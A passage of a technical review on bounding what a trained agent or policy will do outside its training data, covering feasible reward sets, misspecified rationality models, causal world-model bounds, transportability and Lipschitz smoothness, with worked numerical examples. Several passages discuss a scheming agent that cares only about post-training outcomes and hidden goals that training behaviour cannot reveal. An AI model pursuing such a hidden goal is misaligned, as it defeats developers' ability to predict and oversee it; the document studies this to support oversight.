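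This calculation protects someone who has to choose without knowing the reward function, such as a developer acting for a human, but it does not protect a developer from an AI with an unknown goal. If C first becomes available in deployment and the agent's goal gives C a reward of 1, the agent will take it. From the feasible set, the developer can conclude only that the agent might take either option. The developer could use the same method to decide whether to block C, but the loss would have to measure harm to people instead of the agent's missed reward.

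Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL estimates how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward function. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M consistent with the feedback, and returns their midpoint, (M + m)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. Estimating policies and dynamics from samples adds a further error, which more samples can make arbitrarily small. More samples do not reduce (M − m)/2, which comes from missing feedback.

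In the paper's experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Rob-ReL estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, which is actually 0.39. It receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between individual trips. Answers from −0.62 to 1.02 are consistent with this data, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could be wrong by up to 1.64.

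The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine even which policy Alice prefers. Sampling error does not explain the width of the range, because Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics. Choosing the midpoint would halve the maximum error in any experiment, since a midpoint is always half as far from each end of a range as the ends are from each other.

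### A penalty for unseen behaviour

Demonstrators who are far from optimal can together shrink the feasible set a good deal if they go to different places. Kim and colleagues tested their method for imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far it falls short of optimal, in a grid world with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The error, measured as how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward function, dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fits a single reward function to the pooled data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

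Some uninformative reward functions survive even so. Kim and colleagues require rewards to add up to one, which excludes the all-zero function, but a function that gives the same reward everywhere still fits any behaviour. They therefore propose a coverage-based penalty. For every combination of state and action that no demonstrator visited, the reward function must make that action worse than the best one by at least a margin δ. A policy that spends a share m of its time on such combinations then falls short of the optimum by at least

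δ × m − ε,

where ε is the smallest of the demonstrators' declared limits. With a margin of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, a policy that spends half its time off the demonstrators' support falls short by at least 0.04.

No observation supports this penalty. In the example with options A and C, if the margin were 0.1 and the demonstrators chose A optimally, C's value could be at most 0.6. The worst regret from choosing A would then fall from 0.3 to zero without any new evidence about C.

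The assumption is cautious if a developer intends to train a policy on the inferred reward function, because training then favors staying where the demonstrators have been. But the policy may miss something good elsewhere. In the grid world, the penalty would exclude the true reward function whenever the best move was to enter a portal that no demonstrator knew about.

The same assumption would be reckless for an AI whose goal is in question. It rules out the possibility that the agent wants to do something it never did in training, which is the central worry about goal misgeneralisation.

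### Errors about rationality

A more basic objection is that the true reward function may not be in the set. Missing data only enlarge the set and weaken the guarantee, but a wrong assumption about how the observed party turns its goals into behaviour can make the guarantee false. Suppose a person picks option A, worth 0.7 to them, out of habit, although option D is worth 0.9. An analyst who assumes optimal choice concludes that D is worth at most 0.7 and that choosing A carries no regret, when the real regret is 0.2.

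Skalse and Abate work out how wrong such an assumption can be before the inference fails. The assumption of optimality allows no error. The Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, still leads to a reward function with the right optimal policies if the real expert takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. If the analyst also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, only the assumed amount of randomness can be wrong.

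A tiny error about behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Under a Boltzmann model with a standard amount of randomness, a person who values A above B by 0.001 picks A 50.025% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks A 49.975% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. Their measure doesn't depend on the size of rewards, so the mistake is scored as a complete reversal, though it would lose only 0.001 of reward in this choice. The loss would be much larger if the same preference governed choices with much higher stakes outside the training support.

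Kim and colleagues' declared limits offer some protection, provided someone knows the right limit. If the analyst allows the creature of habit to fall short by 0.2, D may be worth up to 0.9, so the set again includes the true value and the worst regret from choosing A is correctly calculated as 0.2. When nobody knows the right limit, Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting it while monitoring performance. This may produce a useful reward function, but it does not ensure that the set includes the true one.

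The analyst also cannot learn the degree of rationality from the same behaviour alone, because an agent that maximises a reward function acts exactly like one that minimises the negative of that function. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations does not eliminate degenerate solutions to this problem.

Habit and fatigue are less of a concern with an AI, because developers can run it as often as they like under controlled conditions. The AI's time horizon is a greater concern. Skalse and Abate show that the standard models also fail if the analyst is wrong about how heavily the observed party discounts later rewards. An extreme case is a schemer that cares only about what happens after training. An analyst who counts only rewards within training episodes will see its goal as the all-zero reward function. The analyst has to exclude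 that function to get any guarantee, and doing so would also exclude the schemer's goal.

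## Bounds from the agent's model of the world

Work on feasible reward sets treats the agent's goal as unknown, whereas Bellot and colleagues treat its beliefs as unknown. They assume that an observer knows which utility the agent maximises, has watched it act in training, and wants to predict its choice after a particular change in the environment. The resulting bounds are on the agent's actions, and they cover an agent with a hidden goal only if the observer also assumes something about how far that goal can differ from the observed utility.

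### Beliefs that fit the training data

A structural causal model consists of variables, hidden background factors with fixed probabilities, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables and the hidden factors. Unlike an ordinary probability distribution, which describes only how often things happen together, it also implies what would happen if someone overrode one of the rules, for example with a drug that sets a patient's blood pressure regardless of what it would otherwise have been.

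Bellot and colleagues suppose that an agent behaves as if it had such a model and always made the decision with the highest expected utility according to it. They call the agent grounded if, for every decision available in the training environment, its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows. They think this assumption might be reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement learning in that environment.

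Grounding settles the probabilities but not the rules behind them. In the paper's medical example, the agent chooses between two treatments, d₀ and d₁, for patients whose blood pressure Z is either 0 or 1. The patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. In deployment, patients also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. This table shows which patients recover in training, and which would recover in deployment according to two different models:

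| Type | Z in training | Training (d₀ / d₁) | Deployment, model A (d₀ / d₁) | Deployment, model B (d₀ / d₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| All | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models imply the same training results, so an agent with either one is grounded. But in deployment, an agent with model A would choose d₁ and an agent with model B would choose d₀.

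The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure in training is always 0. A blood pressure of 1 is well within the training support, since 40% of patients have it and its density ratio is only 2.5, but none of those patients belong to these three types. The absence of such patients is a structural violation of positivity, but no check on the recorded data could find it, because nobody records the types. Reweighting the patients by blood pressure would give recovery rates of 50% under d₀ and 100% under d₁, which are wrong under both models.

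### The smallest possible preference gap

The preference gap between d₁ and d₀ is how much more utility the agent expects from d₁ than from d₀ after the shift. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. An observer who doesn't know the agent's model can work out the smallest gap that any grounded model allows. If that gap is positive, the observer can rule out d₀, and the agent is weakly predictable. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. With only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

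Suppose that utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that the agent observes nothing about the individual case before deciding, and that it knows the shift will set Z to some value z. The smallest gap then follows in four steps:

1. Setting Z to z changes nothing in cases where Z would have been z anyway. Grounding therefore determines what the agent believes about these cases.
2. Training shows nothing about how the other cases would turn out with Z set to z. The success rate under d₁ is lowest if they all fail, which leaves only P(z and success under d₁).
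3. The success rate under d₀ is highest if the other cases all succeed. Failures then come only from the cases where Z would have been z anyway, so the rate is 1 − P(z and failure under d₀).
4. Subtracting the highest rate for d₀ from the lowest rate for d₁ gives

smallest gap = P(z and success under d₁) + P(z and failure under d₀) − 1.

This is the simplest case of Theorem 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that some grounded model always reaches the lower limit, so improving on it requires further data or assumptions. They apply the reasoning behind no-assumption bounds to what an agent believes would happen.

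In the medical example, 40% of training patients have a blood pressure of 1 and recover under d₁, and 20% have that blood pressure and fail to recover under d₀. The smallest gap in favour of d₁ is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is the gap in model B. With the treatments swapped, the smallest gap in favour of d₀ is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. The agent's preference for d₁ could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. This range is narrower than the original −1 to 1, but it rules out neither treatment.

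### How common the new condition must be

Suppose instead that 80% of training patients have a blood pressure of 1, and that among them d₁ succeeds 95% of the time and d₀ only 10%. Then 76% of all patients have this blood pressure and recover under d₁, while 72% have it and do not recover under d₀. The smallest gap is 0.76 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.48, so the observer can rule out d₀. This holds for every grounded model, including those in which the other 20% of patients respond to the treatments in the opposite way.

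If the decision does not affect Z, the formula simplifies. Let f be how often Z equals z in training, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of the two decisions in those cases. Then

smallest gap = f × (1 + s₁ − s₀) − 1.

With success rates of 95% and 10%, the bound depends on f as follows:

| Share of training cases with Z = z | Smallest gap | Can the observer rule out d₀? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | No |
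| 40% | −0.26 | No |
| 54% | 0 (approximately) | Borderline |
| 80% | 0.48 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.85 | Yes |

The condition must therefore occur in more than about 54% of training cases. No pair of success rates would bring this threshold below 50%, because s₁ − s₀ can't exceed 1, so the theorem rules nothing out for a condition that most training cases lacked. If the condition never occurred, the bound is −1, which is true of any agent. The theorem therefore gives no information about structural gaps in the values of Z. It is useful when a condition that was common in training comes to hold in every case.

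Theorem 1 also covers agents that observe some context before deciding, such as a patient's age or a user's request. Bounds for a particular context are weaker, because cases where Z would have had another value might all end up in that context once Z is set to z. In the same binary example, the observer can rule out d₀ in a context c only if

P(c and z) × (s₁ − s₀) > 1 − P(z),

with the success rates now measured in that context. Suppose the rates are still 95% and 10%. If half of the patients with a blood pressure of 1 are over sixty, the smallest gap for this group is about 0.23, down from 0.48 for everyone. If only a tenth of them are over sixty, it is about −0.47.

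This is a severe limitation for a language model, whose context is everything it has read so far. For a context that occurs once in a thousand training episodes, Z must have had its deployment value in more than 99.9% of training. This requirement is easier to meet for broad categories of request, but the bound then applies only to the agent's average preference within each category.

### More environments and vaguer shifts

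Training in several environments can strengthen the bound. Theorem 2 covers shifts that set several variables at once, for an agent grounded in environments where experimenters had already set some of them. Suppose that deployment will fix both blood pressure and diet, and that half of ordinary training patients already have the deployment values of both. With success rates of 95% and 10%, the smallest gap is about −0.08, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Suppose another training environment puts every patient on the deployment diet, and 80% of them have the deployment blood pressure. With the same success rates, the bound in that environment is 0.48.

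The observer may also combine environments, taking the highest lower limit for d₁ from one and the lowest upper limit for d₀ from another. Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment in which experimenters have set some of the relevant variables is always at least as informative as the unaltered one. A developer who expects a coding agent to gain access to a live server could therefore simulate that access in some of its training. The benefit depends on the agent being grounded in the simulation and on the simulation reproducing everything else that will affect the outcome.

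The bounds disappear if the agent knows only that something about Z will change. By Theorem 3, such an agent is never even weakly predictable, whatever its training data. When Z has two values, this follows from a single possible shift, which gives every patient the opposite blood pressure from the one they would have had. The training data don't show how any patient would respond at that other pressure. The agent may believe that everyone would then recover under d₁ and nobody under d₀, or the reverse, so the gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

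Theorem 4 recovers some information if both the agent and the observer know how common each observation will be after the shift. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the medical agent to an older population, where 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. For patients with that blood pressure, the smallest gaps are −0.55 in favour of d₁ and −1 in favour of d₀, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the drug gives everyone this blood pressure. In the example with success rates of 95% and 10%, raising the share of such patients from 80% to 90% gives a smallest gap of about 0.42, so d₀ is still ruled out. Theorem 4 gives only a sufficient condition, so some agents that fail it may be predictable anyway.

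Some of an agent's beliefs can't be determined from its behaviour even without a shift. Under one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have served them equally well had they belonged to a different group. An agent never sees the same person in both groups during training. Bellot and colleagues prove that the difference the agent believes group membership makes could lie anywhere in a range of width 1, which always includes zero. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent considers its decisions unfair or close to fair.

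### Imperfect beliefs and hidden goals

Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded, so Bellot and colleagues also consider approximate grounding. In their example, the agent's probability for any event may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. They sample distributions within that limit and estimate that the medical agent's smallest gaps are −0.55 for d₁ and −0.88 for d₀. Random samples can miss the worst case, which is slightly lower. If both probabilities in the formula for d₁ are 0.1 too low, the gap is −0.6. The corresponding worst case for d₀ is −0.9.

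Errors of this size don't necessarily invalidate a strong result. The bound of 0.48 would drop to 0.28, which still rules out d₀, and would reach zero only if the agent's probabilities could be wrong by 24 percentage points. An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility, in which case the observer must require the smallest gap to exceed the smallest difference the agent reliably acts on.

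A hidden goal is harder to allow for. Suppose the medical agent has learned its own notion of a healthy patient, which differs from the biomarker that its developers record as utility. Bellot and colleagues assume that among training patients whose biomarker indicates health, the agent's own measure also indicates health at least 90% of the time, whatever the treatment or blood pressure. The smallest gap in favour of d₁ is then

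0.9 × P(z and success under d₁) − 1 = 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64,

and in favour of d₀ it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If the required agreement drops from 90% to zero, both bounds become −1.

The relaxation weakens the bound more than these two figures show. A probability multiplied by 0.9 is always less than 1, so this bound is always negative and never rules out a decision. Even the strong example, with its original bound of 0.48, gives −0.32. This happens because the assumption is one-sided and allows the agent to regard every patient with a bad biomarker as healthy. If the two measures also agree on at least 90% of patients with a bad biomarker, the smallest gap in the strong example is 0.9 × (0.76 + 0.72) − 1, or about 0.33. A developer would therefore need evidence both that the agent likes successes and that it dislikes failures.

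Friedl and colleagues object that this approach considers only proxy goals that stay correlated with the real utility under shifts. Bellot and colleagues impose the 90% condition only on training data and say they do not need to know how the goals are related afterwards. But agreement in training is evidence only about deployment cases that the shift leaves unchanged. If the shift introduces cases absent from training, the bound would still be −1 even if the two goals agreed on 100% of the training data. This applies to the code-checking agent, because its training contained no subtly broken code. The relaxation can therefore handle a goal that is slightly wrong throughout training, but it does not protect against the ambiguity in Friedl and colleagues' impossibility lemma.

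### Why assume a world model at all

All these bounds require the agent to act on a single, consistent causal model before and after the shift. In their conference slides, Bellot and colleagues cite theorems that support this assumption for agents that adapt to a large enough set of shifts, agents that have rational preferences over interventions, and agents that do well at a diverse enough set of simple goals. Experiments on language models also provide some evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2022 that a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict legal moves in new positions.

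Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the theorem about adaptation in 2024. As Friedl and colleagues restate it, an agent's model of its environment approaches the true causal model as the agent approaches optimal behaviour under every possible shift. Roughly, the best response to a shift depends on how the variables influence each other, so an agent that always responds well must have learned those influences. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which no policy is best under all conditions and the decision affects only the utility. It also takes the utility function as given.

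This theorem is a weak basis for a guarantee outside the training support, because it assumes that the agent responds optimally to every shift, including those outside it. A developer who knew this would have little need for bounds on the agent's choices. The theorem does give a reason to expect very capable agents to have accurate models of the world, but such a model is compatible with any goal.

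Richens and colleagues proved the theorem about goals in 2025. It applies to an agent that is near-optimal on every compound goal, such as reaching one state and then another, up to some length n. An observer can recover a model of the environment from this agent's choices, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one does not require the agent to handle shifts.

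However, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can meet this standard for goals of unlimited length, at least if its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and goal. Whatever failure rate below 100% is allowed, there is some goal on which the agent falls further short of the best possible success rate. Small errors can compound, so an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one step achieves less than 1% of it on a goal that requires 500 such steps in a row.

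Lu and colleagues replace the global guarantee with a separate guarantee for each transition, meaning a particular result of taking a particular action in a particular state. Their method has the agent choose between getting that result exactly r times in n tries and getting it exactly r + 1 times. The agent's first move reveals which goal it chose. As r increases, an agent that knows the result's true probability p switches to the lower count once r + 1 exceeds p × (n + 1). With nine tries and a true probability of 0.34, it switches at r = 3, and the method estimates the probability as 3.5/10, or 0.35.

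If the agent's success rate on these goals is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ × p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For 49 tries, a δ of 5% and a true probability of 0.5, that is 0.025. The error now shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so shorter goals are enough for a given accuracy. Lu and colleagues prove that any world model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment by a non-trivial amount outside the certified transitions.

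The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's beliefs only about transitions that the developer has already measured. It can't certify beliefs about a situation that nobody has been able to produce.

The result is consistent with Bellot and colleagues, who assume accurate beliefs only about the training environment. But it suggests that a single error limit for the whole environment, such as 10 percentage points, may be too low for some decisions and too high for others. It would be safer to apply the bounds only to decisions whose effects the agent has been shown to understand. Bellot and colleagues also warn that their models exclude feedback loops, so the bounds may be unreliable for an agent whose actions change what it observes next.

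### What a causal diagram adds

The medical agent is unpredictable because hidden factors might influence both blood pressure and recovery. A causal diagram shows which variables influence others, and can rule this out. If nothing hidden affects both, patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 respond just as others would with the second drug. Their recovery rates of 100% under d₁ and 50% under d₀ then also hold in deployment, so the preference gap is exactly 0.5.

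Bellot and colleagues consider the weaker assumption that, among patients with the same value of some recorded variable, those who get a blood pressure of 1 from the second drug respond just like those who have it naturally. Suppose this variable is kidney function, which is either good or poor and which blood pressure may affect. Half of the patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1 have good kidney function. At that blood pressure, d₁ always works, while d₀ works for 60% of patients with good kidney function and 40% of those with poor kidney function. These rates carry over to deployment, but the second drug may change some patients' kidney function in ways that can't be learned from training. The 40% of patients who would have had a blood pressure of 1 naturally remain evenly split, but the other 60% might all end up with good kidney function or all with poor. Between 20% and 80%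 of patients therefore have good kidney function, and d₀ succeeds between 44% and 56% of the time. The smallest possible gap in favour of d₁ rises from −0.4 to 0.44, which rules out d₀.

The improvement comes entirely from the diagram, and a wrong diagram can produce a false guarantee. In the original medical example, a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery. An observer who assumed that nothing affects both would conclude that the agent never chooses d₀, yet an agent with model B prefers d₀ by 0.4. The observer can't detect the mistake from the training data, which fit both models. To justify the assumption, the observer would need an experiment that sets blood pressure directly, or good medical reasons.

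*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a general method for using such diagrams. The method takes data from several source environments and a diagram that marks which variables' rules may differ in the target environment. It searches every set of causal models that fits both, and returns the highest value that a quantity such as an error rate could have in the target.

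This search is manageable because hidden factors matter only through the responses they produce. For example, if recovery depends on blood pressure coded as 0 or 1, each patient either never recovers, always recovers, recovers only at 0 or recovers only at 1. The method can therefore search over the share of patients with each response type and ignore the underlying biology. If the diagram shows that the rule for recovery is the same in two environments, the shares must be the same in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting limit is the lowest that the data and diagram justify. For images and other complex data, they replace the response types with neural networks that share parameters wherever the diagram shows that a rule stays the same.

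Their main experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits. A classifier must say whether each digit is at least five, and the colour of the image agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source environment and 80% in the other. The diagram allows the rule for colour to change in any way in the target. These are the highest error rates that the method found for four classifiers:

| Classifier | Worst-case error in the target |
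|---|---|
| Standard training | 95% |
| Training for the worst source environment (group DRO) | 90% |
| Training for features with a stable relation to the label (IRM) | 65% |
| Trained on greyscale images | 25% |

Three of the four could therefore do worse than random guessing, which is wrong half the time. Judging by colour alone gives error rates of only 10% and 20% in the two source environments, so training there favours the colour rule, even though it fails badly when the correlation reverses. Jalaldoust and colleagues then trained a classifier repeatedly against the worst environments their method could find. It learned to ignore colour and reached a worst-case error of about 25%, the theoretical best. They note that the comparison with the other training methods is not quite fair, because those methods had no access to the diagram.

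Relying on an effect of the label sometimes works better than relying on its causes. In one simulation, a classifier that used an unstable variable was wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the source environments, but 90% of the time in the worst target. Another classifier used only an effect of the label, which followed the same rule in every environment according to the diagram, and its worst-case error was about 5%. A third used only direct causes of the label and was wrong 20% of the time everywhere.

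In these experiments, the analyst has the classifier and can run it on any image, so only the environment is uncertain. Bellot and colleagues' observer is also uncertain about the agent's beliefs. A developer is usually somewhere in between, because they can run an agent in simulated situations but can't reproduce everything it will meet in deployment. Diagrams can also help an agent choose its actions. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, combine a diagram with data from other environments to bound the reward of each action in a new one, so an agent needs less trial and error there.

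Positivity is still needed even with a diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues assume it, meaning that every combination of values of the observed variables has a positive probability. A diagram may justify assuming that patients in two hospitals respond to blood pressure in the same way. But if neither hospital has ever treated a patient with a certain blood pressure, there is no recovery rate at that pressure to carry over, and the smallest preference gap is again −1.

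## Bounds from smoothness

Even without a causal diagram, doctors could make a reasonable guess about the recovery rate at a blood pressure that no hospital has treated. If 70% of patients recover at a pressure of 180, doctors would expect a similar rate at 181. Khan and colleagues turn this kind of expectation into a bound by assuming that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, where L is a Lipschitz constant. If the recovery rate can change by at most one percentage point per unit of blood pressure, it must lie between 60% and 80% at 190.

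The cap applies to average outcomes, because one of two almost identical patients may recover while the other does not. It gives only a range for those averages. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) proves that assumptions yield a single average treatment effect exactly when all the explanations they allow that fit the same data imply the same average outcomes. The Lipschitz cap does not meet this condition, since recovery rates of 60% and 80% at a pressure of 190 both fit the data.

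### From a linear program to a formula

When they evaluate a decision policy, Khan and colleagues need the cap only for the part of the answer that comes from unsupported cases. They bound this part with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. It treats the average outcome in each situation as an adjustable number and searches for the lowest possible contribution from the unsupported situations, under two constraints:

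- In supported situations, the numbers must match a model fitted to the data.
- In any two situations, the numbers may differ by at most L times the distance between them.

The same search in the other direction finds the highest possible contribution. Linear programs usually need a numerical solver, but Khan and colleagues prove that this one has a simple solution. Write μ(s) for the fitted average outcome in a supported situation s, and d(s, x) for its distance from an unsupported situation x. Then

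highest outcome at x = the smallest value of μ(s) + L × d(s, x) over all supported s,

and the lowest outcome is the largest value of μ(s) − L × d(s, x). If the outcome is a probability, the analyst also cuts the range off at 0 and 1.

The formula leaves out the constraints between pairs of unsupported situations because they never tighten the result. Suppose L is 0.1 and the agent fails 10% of the time in a supported situation s. An unsupported situation x is at distance 1 from s, and another, y, is at distance 1.5 from s and 1 from x. Going directly from s to y caps the failure rate in y at 25%. Going through x gives a cap of 20% in x and then 30% in y, which is looser. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so it never gives a lower cap.

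The formula takes much less computing than the linear program. In the worst case, doubling the number of data points makes the linear program take 32 times as long to solve, but the formula only 4 times as long. With unlimited data, the formula gives the narrowest range that follows from the cap. An analyst who also knows that the outcome only rises with some variable can narrow the range further, but must then use the linear program.

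### Yeast and news articles

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets from which they artificially removed support. The first contains 1,299 observations of yeast, each with eight measurements between 0 and 1 and belonging to one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class, and it succeeds if the guess is right. The policy under evaluation guesses each class with the probability given by a logistic regression. The policy that generates the data does the same, except that it never guesses a class whose probability is below 5%.

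They drew 10,000 samples of each size and counted how often the interval came within 0.01 of containing the true success rate. For samples of 10,000 observations, the results were:

| L | Share of intervals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 98.4% |
| No cap | 99.2% |

When L was 1 or 2, the fitted model was usually steeper than L even on the support. In those cases, no set of outcomes could satisfy both constraints, so the method returned no interval. Data can therefore show that L is too small on the support. But if L is large enough there and too small elsewhere, the method still returns an interval, and nothing in the result shows that L is too small.

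To compare widths, they reduced each measurement to "high" or "low" and set L to 1. The intervals averaged 0.0031 wide with 1,000 observations and 0.0017 with 3,000. Intervals from an earlier method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues were 43% to 58% wider. All of these intervals are narrow partly because the policy under evaluation gives each unsupported guess a probability below 5%.

The second dataset records visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site picked featured articles at random and logged the clicks. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits that a more selective policy could have produced. That policy picks from all the articles for users who score above 0.5 on a feature correlated with clicking, and from only the more promising half for everyone else. The researchers then evaluated policies with a lower threshold, which pick from all the articles for some users even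 though the remaining data cover only half the articles for those users.

| New threshold | Data points without support | Reduction in width compared with no-assumption bounds, at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

An L of 1 is a weak assumption, since it lets the click rate go from 0% to 100% as one feature crosses its whole range. It still removes most of the bounds' width, because users just below the old threshold are very similar to users just above it. When checked against the discarded random data, the fitted model's predictions overestimated the click rate, while the bounds for larger values of L consistently overlapped the data's 95% confidence interval.

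### The break-even value of L

Consider again the agent that fails on 1% of supported traffic, where 5% of deployment traffic is unsupported. Suppose that every unsupported input is at distance 0.5 from the nearest supported ones, and that the agent fails 1% of the time on those too. Its failure rate on unsupported inputs is then at most 0.01 + 0.5 × L, so

total failure rate ≤ 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.5 × L).

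| L | Highest failure rate on unsupported inputs | Highest total failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 51% | 3.5% |
| 1.98 or more | 100% | 5.95% |

An L of 0.2 lowers the upper bound from 5.95% to 1.5%. It also limits the failure rate within the unsupported 5%, which the no-assumption bounds do not.

If the developer can tolerate a total failure rate of 2%, the guarantee holds only if L is at most 0.4. This break-even value is more informative than a bound based on one assumed L. Someone who reads "at most 1.5%" and doubts that L is 0.2 can't tell whether a slightly larger value would matter. With the break-even value, they can see that the 2% limit holds unless failures rise from 1% to more than 21% over a distance of 0.5, and can judge how likely that is. For this reason, Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value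 of L. In the Yahoo data, a threshold of 0.3 guarantees a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L is at most 0.5.

The break-even value depends on how often the agent fails near the edge of its training support, which can differ from its average failure rate. If it still fails 1% of the time overall but 10% of the time on the inputs closest to the gap, the break-even value drops from 0.4 to 0.22.

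Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, add a way to judge whether the break-even value is plausible. They raise L until the conclusion fails, then compare that L with slopes in the supported region. For each supported data point, they calculate a fitted model's slope between that point and every other supported point, and take a high percentile of those slopes. The largest of these percentiles is the benchmark. They use percentiles instead of maximum slopes because noise can make the maximum far too large.

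The choice of percentile matters. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, the 80th percentile gave an L of about 5 and the 95th gave about 14. Only the larger values reliably produced intervals that contained the true contribution of the poorly supported region. They also used data on 539 people from a randomised experiment that offered unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. The bonuses shortened unemployment by roughly 18%. After they artificially reduced the overlap, a standard estimate that drops people in the poorly supported region exaggerated this effect, and its confidence interval missed the true value. Their interval for the missing contribution contained the true value even with the 80th percentile.

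In the unemployment data, the 95th percentile was 0.32, less than a fortieth of the value in the simulation. The unemployment data have 60 variables and the simulation has one, so people are further apart and the change per unit of distance is smaller. Because L depends on the distance measure, the lower value doesn't show that unemployment is that much more predictable than the simulated outcome.

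Ma and colleagues also criticise Khan and colleagues for relying on the fitted model. If the model underestimates failures by two percentage points near the edge of the support, the upper bound beyond the edge can be two points too low. Ma and colleagues' intervals include a margin for sampling error. However, their method assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance, which in practice they estimate.

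### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Susmann and colleagues don't assume smoothness. Their non-overlap bounds correspond to an unlimited L, so they need only a known minimum and maximum for the outcome, with no distance measure. For a treatment effect, the width is the share of people who almost never get the treatment plus the share who almost always do. Suppose these shares are 3% and 4%, and the part of the effect that the data identify is 0.10. The unknown outcomes of the 3% with treatment could add as much as 0.03, and those of the 4% without it could subtract as much as 0.04. The effect therefore lies between 0.06 and 0.13, a range of 0.07 that excludes zero.

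The interval's width also depends on the threshold the analyst chooses for "almost never". Trying many thresholds and reporting the narrowest interval would normally overstate the precision. Susmann and colleagues correct for this by simulating the errors of all the candidate intervals together. With 162 combinations of settings, the correction increased the margin of error by only about 10%.

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) also use the Lipschitz cap in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, but they study policies that change each person's existing exposure, for example by cutting it by a fifth, instead of assigning everyone the same level. AI developers face similar questions, such as what would happen if every task took 20% longer.

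Such a change can leave the support even when every variable stays within its usual range. Koo and colleagues studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley, where exposures to several pesticides rise and fall together. When they reduced all seven classes of pesticide by 20%, at least 97% of the resulting combinations stayed within the supported region, but nearly half fell outside it when they reduced only the neonicotinoids by 20%. An agent might likewise have had access to a live server in some training tasks and administrator rights in others, but never both at once.

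For each unsupported combination, Koo and colleagues take the failure rate at the nearest supported point and add or subtract L times the distance to that point. This is simpler than Khan and colleagues' formula but can give a wider range. For example, if L is 0.1 and the nearest point has a failure rate of 10% at distance 1, the cap is 20%, even if a farther point with a failure rate of 2% at distance 1.5 would give a cap of 17%. With a small adjustment at the edge of the support, the simpler rule lets them calculate valid confidence intervals.

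In a standard analysis of the pesticide data, which uses the fitted model's predictions everywhere, cutting neonicotinoids by 8% or more lowers the risk of high blood pressure. Koo and colleagues instead let the risk change by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, a limit they based on slopes in the supported data. With that limit, the interval for the effect includes zero for every reduction of 12% or more. The standard conclusion about large reductions therefore depends on predictions for combinations that are rare in the data.

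In their simulations, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true effect between 59% and 97% of the time, and coverage did not steadily improve with larger samples. Their own intervals contained it at least 95% of the time in every reported setting. Coverage was still 97% when they set L to half the correct value and fell to 93% at a quarter, so moderate mistakes about L did little harm in these simulations.

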